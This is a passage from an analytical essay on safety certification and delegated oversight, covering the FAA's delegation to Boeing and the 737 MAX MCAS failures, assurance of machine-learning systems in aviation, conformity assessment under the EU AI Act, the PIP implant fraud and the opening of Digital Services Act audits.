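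Much of the evidence about the aircraft's systems comes from a system safety assessment. Engineers list what each system does, work out what would happen if it failed or acted at the wrong moment, and rank the effects by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. Section 25.1309 of the federal rules (reproduced on the website CustomsMobile) requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. That wording dates from 2024, but the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) already advised manufacturers to combine safeguards such as backups to make catastrophic failures extremely improbable.

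FAA guidance turns these phrases into numbers, and the same ranking largely determines how strictly the manufacturer has to develop the software:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
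| Major | A much heavier workload for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Minor | A slight increase in workload | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | D |
| No effect on safety | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure for catastrophic failures from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) for all the aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 100 is an assumed round number, so the figure is more a convention than a measurement.

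If engineers classify a catastrophic failure as major, this scheme allows it to happen 10,000 times as often. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours annually. Across that fleet, a failure at the catastrophic limit would happen about once in 333 years, while a failure at the major limit would happen about 30 times a year.

Software does not wear out as a pump does, so it has no comparable failure rate. Engineers instead control how they write it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a means of compliance. It sets 71 objectives for level A software and requires independence for 30 of them, meaning that someone other than the developer must do the verification. Level C has 62 objectives, of which only five require independence. The severity ranking therefore also determines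 how much of the verification developers may do themselves.

Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement down into more detailed ones, trace those to lines of code, and trace the requirements to tests. They must explain or remove any code that doesn't trace to a requirement. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This is a good way to find code that departs from its requirements, but it offers little protection if the requirements are wrong.

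### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has delegated work to private persons for more than 50 years. Under the older system it appointed individual engineers, who might work for the manufacturer but dealt regularly with an FAA contact. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it fully implemented in 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company, and a unit of the company's employees makes findings on the agency's behalf. During the MAX programme, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of these employees, who were called authorised representatives.

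The FAA itself issues the type certificate, writes special conditions, grants exemptions, and decides whether an unusual design is as safe as one that follows the rules exactly. It can also keep any finding of compliance for itself. The agency designed the ODA programme to delegate well-understood, low-risk work while staying directly involved in safety-critical or new designs.

The share of certification work delegated to the manufacturer can change during a project. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. Some increase is reasonable, since a regulator may hand over a task once it has settled the difficult questions. But the handover is dangerous if the design changes afterwards, as it did with the MAX.

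### How Boeing classified MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and mounted in a different position, which affected the aircraft's handling in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor on the fuselage showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

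In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported that Boeing's safety assessment had ranked an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the resulting stabiliser movement and correct it quickly. Federal guidance allowed about four seconds for such a response. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but according to the NTSB it simulated only the stabiliser movement, not a failed sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings and given the pilots more to work out.

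Boeing had evidence that pilots might take longer than four seconds to respond. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents from 2015 to 2018, and several authorised representatives knew of it. None of them told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

The ranking also affected the design. If Boeing had classified an unintended activation as catastrophic, it could hardly have defended a system that one broken sensor could trigger. In December 2015, an authorised representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The FAA certified MCAS with that vulnerability.

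Commercial pressure also affected how Boeing described MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing later replied that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS. The House committee acknowledges that some documents Boeing gave the FAA presented MCAS as new, so Boeing did not entirely hide the system from the regulator.

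### The redesign that nobody reassessed

In March 2016, after flight tests, the two leaders of Boeing's MAX programme approved a more powerful version of MCAS. The new version could act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, instead of 0.6. One of the two, the chief project engineer, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

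Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS after the redesign or analyse the possible effects of single and multiple failures. It also failed to update the relevant certification plans or notify the FAA office that supervised its delegated work. On the day the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked another FAA office for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials agreed without knowing that the redesign had made it stronger. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

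The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign, having taken part in flights it affected, but they did not tell the offices responsible for safety analysis and pilot training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS and then delegated them to Boeing. It concluded that the agency had been unable to independently assess how Boeing handled the system.

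In June 2016 a representative asked what would happen if a sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. On 29 October 2018 a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault activated MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after regulators in China, the EU and Canada had done so.

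Pilots and mechanics also played a part. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it. But the crew of a new aircraft should not have to depend on an extra pilot happening to be in the cockpit. The underlying fault was in Boeing's specification, so checking the code against that specification would not have revealed it.

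### Pressure on delegated staff

An authorised representative works for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays their salary, decides their promotions and supervises their work. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Both leaders of the MAX programme knew of the results and told investigators that pressure was not a significant problem. The JATR also found signs of undue pressure.

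These figures do not show that pressure caused any particular decision about MCAS. The committee documented four cases in which representatives failed to pass important information to the FAA, and found that not all of these failures broke a rule. In several cases, representatives raised a concern with colleagues, who explained it away, and it went no further. A survey about pressure would miss engineers who were sincerely persuaded by their colleagues.

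The ODA had made this kind of failure more likely. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the agency from handling many individual enquiries. The JATR found that these layers kept representatives from communicating concerns freely. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The FAA could still remove a representative who performed badly, but it rarely did, and one removal took more than three years.

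### Staffing, expertise and the safety record

The practical argument for delegation is that the FAA could not do the work itself. Daniel Elwell, its acting head in 2019, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to take over all delegated work. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 62 of the 1,500 representatives at Boeing.

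Expertise is a better argument for delegation, because money alone would not solve a lack of expertise at the FAA. The people who understand a new flight-control system best are usually those who built it, and an FAA engineer who arrives late may miss problems they would notice. Regulators elsewhere delegate for the same reason. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the US transport secretary called the delegation system well established and recommended that the FAA keep using it. The committee also concluded that treating the Boeing 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer.

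Defenders also cite the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 over tens of millions of flights. This record is impressive, but it is weak evidence for the ODA in particular. It excludes both MAX crashes, which involved non-US airlines. It also reflects good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and the FAA had approved many of the aircraft designs in service under the older system of individual engineers.

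The critics included three unions representing FAA employees. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, they warned that the agency was moving staff from early checks to audits after certification. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to trust that a company with a large financial incentive will always make appropriate findings. The unions had an interest in keeping their members' jobs, but they specifically predicted that unsafe designs would enter service in large numbers before an audit found them.

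Moving every finding back to the FAA would not have removed the conflict of interest, because the agency had one too. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on rudder cables for the MAX and lightning protection for the 787. In a later survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. Still, a regulator that lacks the time or confidence to disagree with a manufacturer will gain little by taking over its certification work.

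The evidence supports delegating routine findings more than delegating judgements about severity. Thousands of checks on seats, wiring and materials have familiar answers, and an auditor can sample them. The classification of MCAS was a single judgement based on a guess about how frightened pilots would behave, and much of the later analysis depended on it.

### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

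Congress addressed several of these failures in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA cannot delegate findings on a critical design feature of an airliner until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour, such as the assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds.

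The law also requires the FAA to approve new delegated staff in a manufacturer's ODA unit and assign its own advisers to them. Members of the unit may contact the agency directly, and managers who interfere with their work risk civil penalties. But the manufacturer still employs the members. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly through salaries and the order of layoffs.

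Boeing had another accident on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers had opened the plug at Boeing's factory for a repair and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. There was no record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check. In its 2025 findings the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff. It also faulted the FAA, whose inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with the same removal process.

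This failure was in production, not in the type design. It also suggests that withdrawing delegation is not enough. The FAA had taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so its own inspectors had cleared this aircraft for delivery. Although they were more independent than the manufacturer's staff, their final inspection could not make up for a record missing from an earlier stage.

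In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for safety violations at Boeing around the time of the accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to approve a MAX that the member had judged non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member's judgement was sound, and the alleged pressure came more than two years after the new law.

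### Boeing's authority in 2026

Two weeks after proposing those fines, the FAA (2025) allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency had withdrawn that power for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Based on about eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that both had made comparable findings on production quality, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the power to Boeing for all new aircraft of both models.

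Alternating weeks was a sensible test, and few regulators compare their delegates with their own inspectors so directly. Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, though, so the results may not hold once the comparison ends. Similar findings also don't rule out a defect that neither side could see, such as the missing bolts. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they would have a better chance of finding such defects.

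The FAA has raised the limit on MAX production that it imposed after the door-plug accident from 38 aircraft a month to 47, as Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. That headline overstates Boeing's freedom, because the July decision concerns individual aircraft and, as the magazine Airways points out, does not mean that Boeing is certifying type designs again. In October 2026 Boeing was still seeking the FAA's approval of the 737 Max 10, according to Ostrower in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10*.

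Boeing's wider ODA never lapsed. The FAA renewed it in May 2025 for three years instead of the usual five. Boeing's employees can therefore still make findings about designs, within the limits of the 2020 law.

### Machine learning and the missing chain of requirements

MCAS was conventional software that followed rules its engineers had written. Machine learning poses a further problem because nobody writes the rules. Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera system that finds the runway during landing. Its engineers can state what the system should do, but they cannot break "find the runway" down into detailed requirements about pixels. Instead, they train a neural network on labelled pictures, which adjusts the millions of numerical weights that determine how the network behaves.

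The program that runs the network may be short, since it mostly multiplies and adds. Every line could be traced to a requirement, and a few images might be enough to exercise all of it. The manufacturer could therefore test the code thoroughly without learning whether the network recognises a wet runway at dusk. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, from the engineering standards body SAE International, examined why existing standards could not be reliably used for such systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), states that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and the process that trained it.

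Testing alone cannot show that the most dangerous functions are reliable enough. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour would therefore take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation by one system. The test conditions would also have to match real service. Conventional software has the same difficulty, which is why certifiers rely so heavily on tracing requirements.

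EASA's alternative is "learning assurance", which extends the checks to the data and the training. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements broken down on one side and tests built up on the other. EASA describes how a joint project in 2020 adapted this into a W. The extra strokes cover collecting and checking the data, training the model, and verifying the trained model before engineers install it and test it again. For the runway camera, an assessor would ask whether the pictures included enough wet runways, and whether the network still worked at airports that were not in its training data.

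This evidence would be harder to delegate safely than a wiring check. The manufacturer holds the data and knows how it chose them, so an outsider who sees only the final test results could fail to notice that the data omit a whole category of bad weather. EASA suggests that authorities ask early what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts call for independent assessment. It would also match the effort to the risk. A tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on the output without that check.

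In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In its September 2026 summary of its work, EASA did not mention a second proposal but listed a new draft of its technical guidance, published on 3 June. The specifications in NPA 2025-07 are still proposals.

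The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. They opened a draft for public comment in August 2025 and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft in early December 2026, with a new target of 31 December. The committee plans to follow it in mid-2027 with worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. After publication, the FAA and EASA must still accept the standard as a means of compliance before a manufacturer can use it to certify a learned system.

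## The EU AI Act: from the provider's own checks to market surveillance

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the developer of a tool that scores loan applicants will check its own product, sign a declaration that the product meets the rules and start selling it. The developer will not need a regulator's certificate, which an aircraft manufacturer does need. Public authorities mostly get involved after the product is on sale.

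The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing and judging creditworthiness, or AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Some Annex III systems can be exempt if they do only minor tasks, but Article 6 rules this out for any system that profiles people, as a credit score does.

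None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before the first deadline and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Credit assessment is among the postponed uses, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out.

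Older systems have even longer to comply. If a credit-scoring tool is on the EU market before December 2027, its developer can keep selling copies without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Only tools intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. This gives developers a reason to launch early and then change little, even though a credit-scoring model needs updating as borrowers change.

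### The provider's checks

Suppose a developer, which EU law calls the provider, wants to launch a credit-scoring tool in 2028. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the tool's life. It must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The main danger here is probably unfair refusal. The tool might, for example, give recent immigrants low scores because their credit histories are short.

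The staff must also test the tool against measures and thresholds they chose beforehand. The Act contains no pass mark. This provider might require the actual default rate in each group of borrowers to be within one percentage point of the forecast, while a less careful provider might check only the overall average.

Articles 10 to 15 cover the product, including its training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 covers the organisation by requiring the provider to have a written quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what, how staff design and change the product, and how they handle data and report incidents. Risk management is part of this system.

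The provider then carries out the conformity assessment that Article 43 requires, which for a credit tool is the "internal control" procedure described in Annex VI. The provider's own staff verify that the quality system meets Article 17, compare the technical documentation with the product requirements, and check that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. No outsider takes part, and the staff who do the assessment don't have to be independent of those who built the tool. Annex VI therefore requires less separation than the US bank guidance.

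Finally, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity (Article 47), puts the CE marking on the tool or its documents (Article 48) and registers the tool in an EU database (Article 49). On a credit tool, the CE marking is only the provider's own statement that the tool complies, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a certificate. If the provider later makes a substantial modification, it has to repeat the assessment.

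### The lender's duties

The lender that uses the tool is the deployer. Under Article 26 it must follow the provider's instructions, put trained people with the necessary authority in charge of oversight, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool. It must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative for the tool's purpose. The lender in the earlier example would have had to consider this duty when it opened its website.

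A lender that puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it becomes the provider under Article 25, with all the provider's duties. The 2026 amendments specify that the original developer must then give the lender adequate technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. In the US, the model risk guidance gives a bank that buys a secret model no such statutory claim on its vendor.

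Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from lenders that score individuals, though most private companies are exempt. Before first using the tool, the lender must describe how and how often it will use it, who will oversee it, which groups of people it may affect, what harm they could suffer, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The lender may reuse parts of its existing data protection impact assessment. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, is to provide a questionnaire.

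The lender sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval. A lender that has already paid for the tool is unlikely to decide against using it, so the assessment is more useful as a record than as a check on that decision. An official investigating a complaint can see whether the lender foresaw the problem and what it promised to do about it.

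### After the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs when customers use it. The isolated lender and developer in the earlier example lacked this link. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for credit tools begin.

If the lender has reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. The provider must report serious incidents under Article 73, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination against one group of applicants could qualify. A default rate of 6% instead of the forecast 4% probably would not qualify, though it would alarm a bank supervisor.

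The market surveillance authority can demand the provider's documentation and training data, and the source code if other means of checking fail. Under Article 79 it can order a correction or take the tool off the market. Fines for breaching most of the duties that apply to high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But no article obliges the authority to examine any particular tool, so the number of inspections will depend on its staff and budget.

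Rejected applicants can help the market surveillance authority find cases. They can ask the lender to explain the tool's role in the decision (Article 86) and complain to the authority (Article 85). Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the tool's documentation through the authority, which must request it from the provider or lender if necessary.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

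The alternative to internal control is assessment by a notified body, a certifier, usually a private company, that a member state has designated. The choice between the two depends partly on harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption.

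| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and the other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | The provider, by internal control |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
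| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |
| AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and other products in Section B | Whoever the law for that sector requires, once it includes requirements for AI |

A notified body that follows Annex VII examines both the organisation and the product. It approves the provider's quality system and reviews the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's evidence, it can run its own tests and, as a last resort, ask for the trained model. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the notified body carries out periodic audits during that time.

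Article 31 separates this work from risk management. A notified body must be independent of the provider and of the provider's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop, market or use high-risk systems, and it may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It can therefore tell the maker of a face-recognition system that the test photographs include too few older people, but it can't take a contract to build a better collection.

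The provider still chooses and pays the notified body. Article 45 offers some protection against shopping around for a lenient one, because a notified body that refuses or withdraws approval of a quality system has to inform the others.

In two cases, a public authority is also responsible for the assessment before sale. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so it approves the system and later monitors it. The second case comes from the 2026 amendments, which put the AI Office in charge of certain systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those within the largest online platforms. If such a system needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment, and the Commission delegates the work to a notified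 body.

This second arrangement resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing in that the notified body acts for the Commission, which can withdraw the delegation at once. It is a clear improvement in that the assessors are not the provider's employees. The provider pays the bill but apparently doesn't pick the assessor, since the Commission assigns the work. The remaining conflict of interest is the Commission's, because the AI Office would later have to investigate, and perhaps fine, a company whose system had passed an assessment made in the Commission's name.

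### Duties merged with bank and product rules

A bank that builds its own scoring tool is both provider and deployer. Under Article 17, its existing governance under EU financial law satisfies most of the quality management requirements. The bank must still add AI risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting as the AI Act requires. As a deployer, it can meet its duty to monitor the tool by following the same financial rules. These allowances do not apply to a software company that sells to banks.

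The merger spares banks a second set of compliance procedures, but the two sets of rules have different aims. Financial supervisors mainly want banks to stay solvent. A validator focused on protecting the bank's capital might approve a model that forecasts losses accurately but unfairly rejects people from one district. The duties that banks cannot meet by following financial rules therefore matter most, especially the duty to manage risks to fundamental rights.

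Article 74 also merges supervision, normally making the financial supervisor the market surveillance authority when a bank supplies or uses a high-risk system in its financial business. A software vendor generally answers to a different authority. Germany, for example, is concentrating its AI market surveillance in the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy and telecoms networks, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). Two authorities may therefore hold evidence about the same scoring tool, one from the bank and one from the vendor, and neither will see the whole problem unless they share it. The Act requires national authorities to tell the European Central Bank anything they learn that matters to its supervision of large banks.

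For products in Section A, the maker follows the procedure in the product law, and the assessor checks the AI requirements at the same time. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026), all at Germany's national accreditation body, mapped these procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* and found that they varied widely. Under the original Act, some products could pass after an examination of the product alone, without anyone outside the company looking at how it monitored and updated the AI.

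The Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendments would have added the missing check of the quality system but deleted the AI Act's own rules on examining the documentation and testing the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products might then pass based only on how the provider is organised. The final text requires both kinds of check, along with follow-up audits of the quality system.

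Another gap they identified remains. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires an outside assessment by a notified body. Most custom-made medical devices don't need one, including some whose failure could kill, so the AI in them is exempt from all the high-risk requirements.

The AI Act and EU product law will be merged further. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product makers can skip parts of the AI Act because the law covering their products protects people equally well. The amendments also moved machinery into Section B, so the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

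### Missing standards and certifiers

The European Parliament and Council gave delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as the main reasons for the postponement. A draft standard for the quality management system went out for public comment in October 2025. The standards organisations were still working on 27 November 2026, when the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters because the Act leaves terms such as "appropriate" accuracy open, so the committees that write the standards will in practice decide much of what providers have to do.

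Without standards, providers of credit tools still assess their own systems, but the assessment is vaguer. Providers of biometric systems must go to a notified body if they have no standard or substitute specification to apply. Some product makers can avoid outside assessment under their product law by following harmonised standards, but only if they also apply standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

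Notified bodies are scarce too. A certifier becomes a notified body when a member state designates it, generally after it has obtained accreditation. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in March 2026 that it was the first to obtain accreditation for biometric AI under the Act. The British certifier BSI (2026) obtained temporary accreditation the same month. The Dutch accreditation council granted both accreditations, but neither amounts to designation. Some member states were also late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. This suggests that member states had designated few notified bodies, if any, under the AI Act by late 2026.

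Medical devices face the tightest schedule. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, said in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. If designation then took a year, notified bodies would have about half a year to assess every device with high-risk AI before August 2028.

As a stopgap, the amendments let notified bodies that already assess products assess the AI in them without a new designation, provided that their independence and competence have already been checked under the product law. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It is less clear what they may do after that date. The preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, which would end it about six months before the product duties start, but the article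 itself sets only a deadline for applying.

### The PIP breast implants

Even with enough notified bodies, an outside audit of a quality system can miss fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its approved documents.

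PIP's notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system. Its auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They did not inspect PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived and showed them procedures that looked sound. The fraud came to light in March 2010, when the French medicines regulator inspected the factory after reports that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing. PIP's founder later received a prison sentence for fraud.

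Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what duties a notified body had. In February 2017, the Court ruled that under the medical-device directive of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

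The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the device's end users. National law determines whether those users can claim damages from a notified body that fails in its duties. Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court that June, while French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland liable to other women in 2021. A certifier's legal risk for the same audits therefore depended heavily on the country.

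Under the Court's test, an auditor who looks only at paperwork may never find the evidence that would trigger a deeper search. The EU has since changed its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act calls for periodic audits and allows extra tests, but it does not expressly require unannounced visits.

A dishonest AI provider could copy PIP's method by showing auditors one model and selling another. This fraud would be easier to catch in one respect, if someone decided to check. An auditor could get the software from a customer and compare its files with the approved version, which costs far less than cutting open implants.

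### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics objected to internal control as soon as the Commission proposed the Act. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, supported the proposal overall but wanted stronger institutional safeguards around companies' internal checks. They also wanted vague concepts turned into verifiable criteria. The two problems make each other worse, since a company that judges itself against a vague rule can almost always pass.

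Jacobs and colleagues object that Annex VI requires the provider to assess its quality system only once, while Annex VII requires repeated audits. But a credit model can become more biased over time. If it wrongly rejects most applicants from one district, for example, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid, and the next version of the model trains on the same distorted record. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its system, but no outsider routinely checks whether it does.

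Some of the support for outside assessment comes from organizations that would benefit from it, such as accreditation bodies, which oversee certifiers. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German companies that sell independent testing, has warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the PIP case is a reason to discount any suggestion that a certifier's visit is enough.

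The main reply is that there are too few competent certifiers. The Act's preamble justifies relying on internal control, at least at first, partly by the limited experience of existing certifiers, who come from product safety. A laboratory that tests pacemakers has no particular knowledge of discrimination in lending. Requiring certificates for every hiring, education and credit tool now would cause either long delays or hasty approvals.

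A shortage of certifiers with the right expertise is a better argument for delaying outside assessment than for a permanent exemption from it. Article 43, as reproduced on the website SpringLex, lets the Commission extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses. The Commission must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The capacity condition is circular, because certifiers have little reason to hire experts in lending or recruitment while no law requires their services.

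The Commission could start with the follow-up audits, since Article 43 allows it to extend only part of the procedure. Providers would still launch their tools after internal control, and a notified body would later check whether they were monitoring the tools and acting on the results. This would need fewer certifiers than a full assessment of every tool before sale, and it would address the stage at which self-assessment is weakest. Hiring tools are a more urgent case than credit scoring, because banks already have supervisors with inspectors and decades of experience with models, while the makers of hiring tools have no comparable supervisor.

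## The EU Digital Services Act: yearly risk assessment followed by yearly audit

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content, companies that run very large online platforms, such as Meta and TikTok, must assess every year what harm their services could do, including harm from the algorithms that rank and moderate posts. They must then pay an outside firm to audit them, an external check that the AI Act does not require of most providers. The auditor issues no certificate, and a platform that fails can keep operating, but it must publish the audit and its response.

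These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify, and in August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine), according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. A newly added service's first audit period begins four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor must report within a year of the start of that period. ChatGPT's first audit report should therefore be due around the end of 2027.

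### The cycle, article by article

Article 34 requires a platform to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These are mainly risks to the public, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. The platform has to consider how its design contributes to these risks, including its recommender system, the algorithm that chooses what each user sees. For example, a video platform might examine whether a teenager who watches one dieting video is soon shown mostly dieting videos.

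Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The video platform could limit how many dieting videos it shows in a row and measure whether teenagers then see fewer of them.

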